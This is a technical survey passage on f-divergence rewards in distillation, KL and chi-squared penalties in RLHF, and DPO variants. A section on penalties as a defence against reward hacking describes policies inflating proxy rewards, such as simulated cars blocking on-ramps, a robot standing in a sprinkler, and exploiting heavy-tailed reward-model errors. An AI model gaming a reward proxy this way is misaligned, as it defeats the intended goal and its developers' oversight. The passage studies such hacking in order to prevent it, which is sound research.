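A frozen reward of −f(r) gives the wrong gradient for most f-divergences. The correct reward is r f′(r) − f(r), where −f(r) reflects the student's changing chance of drawing each token and r f′(r) reflects the changing value of f(r) for that token. Freezing the reward drops r f′(r). The dropped term's contribution to the gradient averages to zero for every student and teacher only if r f′(r) is a constant c. Since f(1) = 0, this means f(r) = c ln r, and convexity requires c to be negative. Freezing the reward is therefore exact only for reverse KL and its multiples.

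Even for reverse KL, the gradient from freezing depends on how the divergence is written. The generators u − 1 − ln u and −ln u define the same divergence, but in the three-token example, freezing u − 1 − ln u gives average pushes of (+0.305, −0.348, +0.043) instead of the correct (−0.095, +0.042, +0.053). This would raise the student's probability for token 1, which is already too high.

For the alpha family, by contrast, with generator (u^α − 1)/(α(α − 1)), the frozen reward equals the correct one times 1/(1 − α), plus a constant. When α is between 0 and 1, the update therefore has the right direction but the wrong size, which matters little with Adam. When α is above 1, the factor is negative, so the update goes in the opposite direction to the correct one.

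Jensen-Shannon divergence fails because its generator is smallest at r = 1, so the reward −f(r) penalises every disagreement, including on tokens to which the teacher assigns far more probability than the student does. In the three-token example, the frozen reward gives pushes of (+0.104, −0.117, +0.013), so it suppresses token 2, the token whose probability most needs to increase.

*OPD+* compared both kinds of reward with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B base model as the student. The student initially scored 38.4% on average over three mathematics competitions and 24.6% on a tool-use test.

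| Divergence | Frozen reward | Correct reward | Mathematics, frozen | Mathematics, correct | Tool use, frozen | Tool use, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −r ln r | r | below start | 46.4 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −½[r ln r − (1 + r) ln((1 + r)/2)] | ½ ln((1 + r)/2) | below start | 48.9 | 0 | 60.3 |
| Reverse KL | ln r | ln r − 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |

The tool-use zeros are final scores, while the other scores come from each run's best checkpoint. With the correct rewards, Jensen-Shannon matches reverse KL and forward KL comes close, even though the mathematics settings were tuned for reverse KL. A developer who tried the other divergences with frozen rewards could easily have blamed the divergences for poor results caused by a mistake in the gradient.

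For reverse KL, the rewards ln r and ln r − 1 give the same average gradient, but *OPD+* reports faster early learning with ln r − 1 and attributes it to lower variance. That explanation is doubtful because, when the student matches the teacher, ln r is zero for every token and the update vanishes, whereas ln r − 1 still penalises each sampled token, which only adds noise. The 1.5-point gain in tool use comes from a test with 68 problems and may be due to chance.

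Software introduces another approximation when it takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers. It corrects for the change in the student's probabilities by using the ratio of new to old, but it keeps the log-ratio between student and teacher that it computed before the first step. *OPD+* notes that the resulting gradient equals the reverse-KL gradient only at the parameters that generated the answers.

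### Good values with wrong gradients

Some implementations skip the policy gradient. They estimate the KL from each sampled token and differentiate the estimate directly, holding the token fixed. The resulting gradient contains only the term that a frozen reward leaves out. If the estimate is h(r), the average update is the same as a policy-gradient update with a frozen reward of r h′(r).

The usual reference for such estimates is a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, *Approximating KL Divergence*. Practitioners call the three common estimators k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to the three-token example, where the true reverse KL is 0.483.

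| Estimate | Average value | r h′(r) | Average pushes when differentiated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1: −ln r | 0.483 | −1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| k2: ½(ln r)² | 0.224 | ln r | (−0.095, +0.042, +0.053) |
| k3: r − 1 − ln r | 0.483 | r − 1 | (−0.400, +0.390, +0.010) |

The log-ratio k1 has the right average value, but its derivative averages to zero. The half-squared log-ratio k2 gives less than half the true value here, yet its average gradient is exactly that of reverse KL, as Shao and colleagues show. The estimate k3 has the right average value and is never negative, but differentiating it directly gives the gradient of forward KL.

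*OPD+* cites two earlier papers that discuss such errors in reinforcement learning, *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah and colleagues, 2025).

The mistake can change what an experiment measures. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared two students trained on their own answers to science questions. One used forward KL over the teacher's or student's most likely tokens, and the other used reverse KL with k3 and direct backpropagation. The forward-KL student scored higher at most checkpoints and had higher entropy at all of them. But if the software differentiated k3 as written, both students followed forward KL on average, one with a sum over many tokens and the other with a noisy estimate from a single token. The difference in their results would then not be evidence about the direction of KL.

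### A reward of plus or minus one

In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) discard the size of the log-ratio. Their method, BinaryOPD, gives a sampled token a reward of +1 if the teacher rates it higher than the student does and −1 if the teacher rates it lower. They compared this with the log-ratio reward on seven pairs of models, using the same settings for both rewards. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

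| Student and task | Before training | Log-ratio reward | Reward of ±1 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | 41.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 17.3 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 11.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.0 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 48.1 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 51.5 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 60.9 |
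| R1-Distill-1.5B, programming | 41.6 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 |

The two rewards never differ by more than about a point. Lin and colleagues conclude that distillation needs only the direction of each update and not distribution matching. The first half of that conclusion fits their results, but the second does not follow, because the ±1 reward also minimises a divergence. Total variation has the generator f(r) = ½|r − 1|. When r is above 1, f′(r) is ½ and the correct reward is

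r f′(r) − f(r) = ½r − ½(r − 1) = ½

When r is below 1, the same calculation gives −½. BinaryOPD's reward is twice this, so its average update at a prefix follows the gradient of total variation. The experiments therefore replace KL with total variation, which, like KL, is zero only when student and teacher agree. Wen and colleagues had already distilled students with total variation, but they computed it over the whole vocabulary.

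Under total variation the student can keep overshooting near the target, but Lin and colleagues argue that frequent feedback makes up for this. Once the student passes the teacher's probability, the reward changes sign at the next visit to a similar prefix. To measure how often such visits occur, they recorded 61,440 prefixes over 30 training steps and compared the teacher's internal representations of them. For 18.5% of the prefixes, a prefix from another prompt had an almost identical representation (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99). Most prefixes had no such match, so the argument also depends on the network generalising between less similar prefixes. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ presumably helped too, since it keeps any overshoot small.

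The tests don't show how well BinaryOPD teaches tokens that the student almost never writes. In the three-token example, total variation gave the nearly missed token a much smaller share of the upward push than reverse KL did. Most of the teachers in the table gained their advantage through reinforcement learning, often starting from the student, so their students probably had few entirely new tokens to learn.

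Lin and colleagues also combined the teacher's signal with an incentive to give wrong final answers. They kept only the −1 rewards in correct answers and only the +1 rewards in wrong ones. This is equivalent to halving the BinaryOPD reward, then adding ½ for every token of a wrong answer and subtracting ½ for every token of a correct one. The Qwen3-4B student still scored 64.2 in mathematics. A reward that is the same for every token of an answer gives little information about any one token, so the teacher's token-by-token signal can easily outweigh it.

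### Clipping and thresholds as divergences

Any reward a(r) that never decreases as r grows is the correct reward for some f-divergence. Solving r f′(r) − f(r) = a(r) with f(1) = 0 gives its generator:

f(u) = u · ∫₁ᵘ a(t)/t² dt

The second derivative, a′(u)/u, is nonnegative, so f is convex. This holds for the clipped log-ratio, so clipping replaces reverse KL with another divergence. The new divergence behaves like reverse KL when the two models roughly agree and like total variation when they strongly disagree. Its minimum is still at the teacher, provided the clipping range extends to both sides of zero.

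The formula also explains a surprising set of experiments with the Qwen3-4B student in mathematics. Lin and colleagues divided its sampled tokens at log-ratios of 0.8 and −0.8, which correspond to the teacher's probability being 2.2 times the student's or 0.45 times it. Over 90% of tokens fell in between. They then gave a reward of +1 to some tokens and 0 to the rest:

| Tokens with a reward of +1 | Same average gradient as | Average accuracy |
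|---|---|---|
| ln r above 0.8 (under 1.5% of tokens) | – | 64.5 |
| ln r at least −0.8 | −1 for tokens with ln r below −0.8 | 64.3 |
| All tokens | no reward | 40.3 |

Rewarding fewer than 1.5% of the tokens worked as well as the full log-ratio, which scored 64.1. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the middle row's reward of +1 for all but the most overrated tokens is equivalent to penalizing only those overrated tokens. It doesn't push the rest away from the teacher, although Lin and colleagues take this row to show that training can push the great majority of tokens away without much harm. In the last row, the reward is constant, so the gradient is only noise, which explains why the student ended below its starting score of 42.0.

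A reward given only to the tokens in between is not nondecreasing, and the student trained with it improved less than with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses only the correctness of answers. Penalising only those tokens is equivalent to rewarding disagreement in both directions, and the run that did this failed.

The successful thresholds correspond to divergences that are easier to satisfy than KL. For c = 2.2, the reward in the first row minimises

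Σ_v max(0, p(v)/c − q(v))

which is zero as soon as the student gives every token at least 1/2.2 of the teacher's probability. For this student and teacher, correcting the large shortfalls was enough to bring accuracy close to the teacher's 66.0.

Lin and colleagues apply the thresholds to distillation from several teachers at once. The reward is +1 if all the teachers give a token a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if all give it a lower one. If the teachers disagree, the student follows the specialist for that prompt, but the reward is zero if another teacher's log-ratio has the opposite sign to the specialist's and a magnitude of at least 0.8. With one teacher for mathematics and one for programming, this method scored 32.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 61.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.9% and 60.0% when using only the specialist.

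### Where the sampled gradient is large

Shao and colleagues calculated how much each sampled token contributes to the update. For the loss k2, the absolute pushes on all the logits at one position add up to

2 · |ln r| · (1 − q(y))

The sum is large when the two models assign very different probabilities to the sampled token and the student's probability is low. After distillation from Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the 5% of tokens with the largest absolute log-ratios accounted for 54.1% of the total. The 5% where the student's entropy was highest accounted for only 23.7%, so the two models often already agree at high-entropy positions.

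They then exaggerated this pattern by multiplying each token's loss by 2 − q(y), which gives unlikely tokens up to twice the weight. The teacher remains a fixed point, because ln r is still zero there. On MATH-500, the small student's accuracy rose from 66.55% to 67.65%, and to 69.20% when they rescaled the weights to average 1. Randomly shuffling the rescaled weights among the tokens kept more than half of this last gain, reaching 67.95%. Either uneven weights help regardless of which tokens receive them, or differences of this size arise by chance. With a 4-billion-parameter student, the weighting helped on some tests but lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 17.08% to 14.17%.

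### Selecting tokens whose gradient is reliable

A large update from one sampled token can also be mostly noise. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) measures how well a single sample estimates the reverse-KL gradient at a given prefix. It compares the squared length of the true gradient, the signal, with the average squared error of the estimate, the noise:

signal = Var_q(ln r)

noise = E_q[ (ln r − b)² · (1 − q)/q ] − Var_q(ln r)

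These lengths use the geometry that KL induces on distributions, so a change in the logits counts according to how much it changes the probabilities. Subtracting the constant b from every reward does not change the average gradient but can reduce the noise. The noise is lowest when b is the average of ln r over the vocabulary, with weights proportional to 1 − q.

In the three-token example, the signal is 0.215 and the noise is 6.50 even with the best b, so the expected squared error of a one-sample estimate is about 30 times the squared length of the gradient. Most of the noise comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the student rarely samples but which cause large updates when it does. If only two tokens were possible, the best b would remove the noise entirely.

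The method ranks positions by signal-to-noise ratio and trains only on the highest-ranked ones. Because the student may still learn little from a reliable gradient, the method combines this ranking with existing measures of usefulness, such as the student's entropy or its disagreement with the teacher. One version favours positions that score well on either signal-to-noise ratio or usefulness, and another requires both. The training objective is still the sampled reverse KL.

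The tests used students of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter student on medical questions. In several settings, training on 0.1% to 1% of the tokens matched or exceeded training on all of them. This result agrees with the threshold experiment of Lin and colleagues, although they selected tokens by the size of the disagreement and did not account for noise.

However, the ranking requires some of the work that sampling tokens was meant to avoid, because the method needs the highest logits of both student and teacher at every prefix to estimate the ratio. A developer who already has those logits could average the loss over the candidate tokens, as *P²-MOPD* does, and avoid much of the sampling noise.

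## Reward maximisation with a penalty for leaving the reference model

In distillation a teacher supplies the target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the target follows from a reward and a penalty. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high score from it, and subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model q₀:

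J(q) = Σ_y q(y) R(y) − β · D(q, q₀)

Here y is a complete output for some prompt, R(y) is its reward, and β sets the weight of the penalty. D is usually the reverse-KL penalty KL(q‖q₀), and the main alternative is the forward-KL penalty KL(q₀‖q).

### The target behind each penalty

Both are cases of D = Σ q₀ f(q/q₀). The model now has the first place in the divergence, so u ln u generates the reverse-KL penalty and −ln u the forward-KL penalty. At the maximum of J, the derivative with respect to each q(y) must vanish, apart from a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

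R(y) − β f′(q(y)/q₀(y)) − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives the target p:

p(y) = q₀(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (R(y) − λ)/β )

If no positive q(y) solves the equation because the reward is too low, p(y) is zero.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Target p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u ln u | ln u + 1 | q₀ exp(R/β) / Z |
| Forward KL | −ln u | −1/u | β q₀ / (λ − R), with λ above every reward |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | q₀ · max(0, 1 + (R − λ)/(2β)) |

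Only the reverse-KL target has an explicit normalising constant, Z = Σ q₀ exp(R/β). For the other two, one has to find λ numerically. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the forward-KL target and note that it can include outputs that are impossible under the reference model, if they have a higher reward than every output that is possible under it. The other two penalties become infinite if the trained model gives such outputs any probability.

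Suppose the reference model gives three outputs equal probability, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. The targets are:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.42, 0.07 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.12 | 0.46, 0.42, 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 1, 0, 0 |

A tenfold change in β moves the target much further than a change from one KL to the other. At β = 0.05, chi-squared splits probability between the two good outputs 2 to 1 and gives the bad one none. Reverse KL splits it between the good outputs about 7 to 1. Forward KL leaves 2% on the bad output, because its penalty would be infinite if that output had zero probability.

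In all three formulas, p/q₀ depends on an output only through its reward. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their reference proportions, whatever the β and for any strictly convex f. If the reference model writes one correct solution 9% of the time and another 1% of the time, and everything else is wrong, then even a vanishingly weak penalty leads to 90% and 10%. (Total variation is not strictly convex, and its optimum need not be unique.)

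For the same reason, changing the penalty amounts to reshaping the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that a forward-KL penalty with reward R has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with reward −β ln(λ − R), up to a constant. In the example with β = 0.05, the transformation reduces the best output's reward lead over the second-best from 0.1 to 0.09, and its lead over the worst from 1 to 0.20. A forward-KL penalty thus preserves most of the reward difference between good outputs but shrinks the difference between good and bad ones.

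### Reverse KL to the tilted reference

With the reverse-KL penalty, the whole objective is itself a divergence. Substituting the target gives

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) [ ln q(y) − ln q₀(y) − R(y)/β + ln Z ] = −J(q)/β + ln Z

Z does not depend on the model, so maximising J is the same as minimising reverse KL to p. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat q₀ as a prior, exp(R/β) as evidence and p as the posterior. They argue that this separates the question of which distribution one wants from the question of how to approximate it, which reinforcement learning mixes up. The Bayesian view also explains the purpose of the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want.

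Korbak and colleagues mention, but do not explain, a finding from earlier RLHF experiments that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(q‖q₀). The targets show the same pattern if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with variance σ². Tilting then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2·KL). This match is only suggestive, because the experiments measured models during training, not at their optimum.

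For other penalties, J measures a different kind of distance from the target. Writing u = q/q₀ and u* = p/q₀, and assuming that the target gives every output some probability,

J(p) − J(q) = β Σ_y q₀ [ f(u) − f(u*) − f′(u*)(u − u*) ]

The sum is KL(q‖p) for u ln u, Σ (q − p)²/q₀ for (u − 1)², and Σ q₀ [q/p − 1 − ln(q/p)] for −ln u. The last is not a forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward-KL penalty does not in general follow the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target, so the usual description of forward KL as mode-covering does not carry over to such training.

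The penalties also act differently during training. When the model has almost stopped writing an output y, forward KL still pushes its probability back up with a strength of about β q₀(y), while the pushes from reverse KL and this chi-squared penalty shrink with q(y). Some training runs may use the forward-KL push unintentionally, because directly differentiating the k3 estimate of reverse KL produces it. Those runs move toward the forward-KL target instead of the reverse-KL one. GX-Chen and colleagues name GRPO as a method that may have differentiated the estimate this way.

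### Reward scale and penalty strength

RLHF often makes a model's outputs less varied, and many researchers blame the mode-seeking character of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is usually the problem, and that a perfect optimiser would lose variety too. Under the reverse-KL target, two outputs compare as

ln( p(y₁)/p(y₂) ) = ln( q₀(y₁)/q₀(y₂) ) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

Rewards affect the optimal policy only through R/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. With β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If a reward model scores two answers even slightly differently, almost all of their combined probability will then go to one of them.

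When the output with the higher reward is less likely under the reference model, β determines which output the trained model prefers. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small problem with two good outputs. One had a reference log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reference log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1. The formula gives them equal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. In training, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

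Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target becomes flat over good outputs. It picks as an anchor z the good output with the highest reference probability. Every output y whose reward reaches a threshold then receives

R(z) + β · [ ln q₀(z) − ln q₀(y) ]

Multiplying q₀(y) by the exponential of this reward over β cancels q₀(y), which leaves the same value for all good outputs.

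In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all runs but one settled on a single answer, usually "1", which was more likely under the starting model. Many MARA runs produced both answers about equally often. The theory only partly explains the collapse of the ordinary runs. When rewards are equal, the target distribution keeps the reference model's proportions, so "1" should stay more likely than "2", but neither should disappear. Noise in the sampled gradients probably caused the runs to lose one answer.

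They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended chat, adding MARA to the reinforcement-learning algorithm RLOO. They used one reward model for training and another for testing.

| Method | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

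The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of kinds, so only the last row is clearly ahead of RLOO. MARA did not improve on the two standard methods in a measure of variety in meaning. In a drug design test, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, compared with 6,569 for a leading method.

### Other explanations of lost variety

GX-Chen and colleagues assume a model flexible enough to match its target. If the model cannot represent the target, the direction of the KL divergence matters, as it did for the strings AA and BB. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps the older explanation and criticises methods that choose a more diverse target but still use reverse KL to approach it.

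*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two explanations when rewards are 0 or 1. With a small β, the ideal target is close to the reference model restricted to valid outputs. A real network may be unable to spread over all the valid outputs without also producing invalid ones. Suppose one model is valid 99% of the time and spreads evenly over ten answers that are equally likely under the reference. Another always gives the same one of those answers and is valid 99.9% of the time. The second model has about ln 10 = 2.3 nats more divergence but earns 0.009 more reward, so it has the higher J once β is below about 0.004. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes the qualitative prediction that collapse results from the combination of reverse KL, a weak penalty and limited capacity.

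*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that averaging the reward under q creates a pressure towards collapse, which the KL penalty merely opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's probability for that outcome. If the quotient R/q is held fixed when differentiating, the gradient is Σ R ∇ln q, which for nonnegative rewards is a forward-KL step towards a distribution proportional to reward. Like GX-Chen and colleagues, the paper repairs the target instead of tuning β.

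Few papers compare the two KL penalties directly. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL for a second penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model that generated the current batch. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and three seeds, forward KL gave steadier training but a lower final reward. Neither result is surprising if forward KL leaves more probability on poor outputs, as it does in the three-output example. The same β imposes different constraints under the two penalties, so a fair comparison has to tune β separately for each.

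### Penalties as a defence against reward hacking

The penalty in RLHF is meant to limit reward hacking more than to preserve variety. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the intended one. It can happen because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and a language model can raise its score by producing text unlike that data.

Suppose a nonsensical output has a reference probability of one in a billion but now makes up 1% of what the model writes, while all other outputs keep their reference proportions. At β = 0.05, for the target to give this output 1% probability, its reward must exceed that of the others by 0.05 under forward KL, 0.8 under reverse KL and about a million under chi-squared. Forward KL barely increases because it averages over the reference model, which almost never writes this output.

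A simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the same ranking of the two KLs. The base distribution is a normal curve, and the hacked one moves 5% of its probability to a new peak six standard deviations away. The policy also drifts a little for harmless reasons, with or without the new peak. With a drift of 0.3, the new peak raised forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. With a drift of 1, it raised them by 11% and 143%. Moving the peak further out leaves forward KL at about the peak's share of the probability, while reverse KL grows with the square of the distance. Without drift, chi-squared would be about 10¹³, which is a strong warning but hard to use in training.

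### Heavy-tailed errors and unlimited measured reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that reverse KL also fails if the reward model makes sufficiently extreme errors. They write the measured reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. Their basic theorem is that, if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any number M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average measured reward above M and a KL below ε.

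The construction makes outputs with extreme measured rewards slightly more common. Suppose that under the reference model, the measured reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy raises the share of outputs with rewards above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The average measured reward rises by 15, while the divergence from the reference model is about 0.0003 nats. A higher threshold would give the same gain with even less divergence. If the probability were instead e^(−t), raising the share above one million to 10⁻⁵ would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

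Almost all of the policy's outputs are still those of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average can exceed the reference level only by an amount that goes to zero as the KL does. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The formula for the reverse-KL target also breaks down when R is heavy-tailed, because Z = Σ q₀ exp(R/β) is then infinite for every β.

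If the error and the true reward are instead independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward under the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to 0. Independence is a strong assumption that Kwa and colleagues consider likely to be false in practice.

The paper tests whether rewards are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. For random tokens, it was unclear whether the larger model's rewards were light-tailed. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which is too little to justify the divergence.

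These reward models thus did not show the danger that the theorem describes. A bounded reward rules it out, and training may not find a bad policy even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues think the failure is more likely when developers cap KL or steer it towards a fixed value, because the policy can then exploit ever more extreme reward errors within the allowed KL.

### Chi-squared penalties on occupancy measures

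A chi-squared penalty closes the loophole if rewards have finite variance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average measured reward can rise by at most σ̃√χ², where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the measured reward under the reference model. In the example with tail 1/t³, a rise of 15 requires a chi-squared of at least 300, and the policy described there has a chi-squared of about 100 million. The penalty can still fail if the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite.

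*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this bound into a guarantee about the true reward. It assumes only that the measured reward, called the proxy, has some positive correlation c with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. In one example, a traffic simulator where the proxy is average speed, self-driving cars learned to block a motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up the traffic already on the motorway but leaves everyone else waiting.

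Their theorem concerns occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/c) · [ G̃ − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. To see why, split the standardised proxy into c times the standardised true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it, whose variance is 1 − c². The remainder's average is zero under the base policy, and by Cauchy-Schwarz it can rise by at most √((1 − c²)χ²) under the new one. Whatever proxy gain is left must come from the true reward.

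With c = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of half a standard deviation at χ² = 1, but no true gain at χ² = 4. The theorem motivates maximising the proxy minus σ̃√(1 − c²)·√χ². A positive right-hand side in the theorem rules out hacking, though maximising this objective does not ensure any improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. Besides traffic, these were a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignored political costs, an insulin controller whose proxy stressed the price of insulin, a grid where a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered, and RLHF. In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, at the best coefficient for each penalty.

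| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
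| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Most of the improvement in the insulin task came from comparing occupancy measures instead of actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Switching from KL to chi-squared was decisive only in the tomato grid. When the penalty compared states alone, KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic task (−1.34 against −2.18) and the pandemic task (−10.24 against −10.68).

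For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, because the whole answer counts as a single action. The RLHF column therefore compares only the divergences. Chi-squared is ahead of KL by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 between seeds. The two kinds of penalty would differ again for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

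A developer would also lack the true reward, and so could not use it to find the best coefficient. The theorem gives a formula for that coefficient, but the formula depends on c. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties did at least work over a wider range of coefficients than penalties on actions.

The main difficulty is estimating the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues have to train a discriminator alongside the policy, as in adversarial imitation. Its output d estimates the log of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The penalty on each step is proportional to exp(d), so an error of 1 in d changes it by a factor of about 2.7. The forward-KL reward in f-VIM was exponential in the same way, and its gradients exploded.

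### Adjusting or dropping the penalty

Developers have moved away from elaborate penalties. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models used a controller that changed β by up to 2% per step to keep the model near a chosen KL. Kwa and colleagues warn about this arrangement, although it made runs with different seeds comparable. Later developers mostly fixed β at a small value.

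Several recipes from 2026, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty for leaving a reference model. When training agents to operate a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. With long sequences of tool calls, the more urgent problem was a mismatch between the model being trained and the slightly different copy that generates its data, so developers now limit this mismatch instead. Lambert adds that rewards from automatic checks are much harder to exploit than reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary.

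## Preference optimisation from pairs: DPO with other divergences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use the separate reward model of RLHF. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and generates no text during training. This works because the formula for the optimal target can be solved for the reward. Each penalty has its own formula and therefore leads to a different loss.

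### From rewards to a loss on pairs

DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model of human choices, in which people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability

σ( R(y_w) − R(y_l) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A reward difference of 1 therefore means a preference of 73%. Let u = q/q₀ be the trained model's probability for a whole answer divided by the reference model's. Under the reverse-KL penalty, the optimal model satisfies R = β ln u + β ln Z. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices then gives the DPO loss:

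−ln σ( β ln u_w − β ln u_l )

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend this to other penalties and call the result f-DPO. For a penalty with generator f, the earlier condition for the optimum rearranges to

R(y) = β f′(u) + λ

The multiplier λ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it also cancels within a pair. The loss becomes

−ln σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) )

For reverse KL, f′(u) = ln u + 1, which gives DPO again.

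### Why f′ must be undefined at zero

The equation for R holds only for answers that have positive probability under the target. For an answer with zero probability, the equation has another multiplier, from the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative. It differs between answers, so it does not cancel. Wang and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that f′ be invertible and undefined at zero. For both KLs, Jensen-Shannon and the alpha family with α between 0 and 1, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so no finite reward is low enough to give an answer zero probability.

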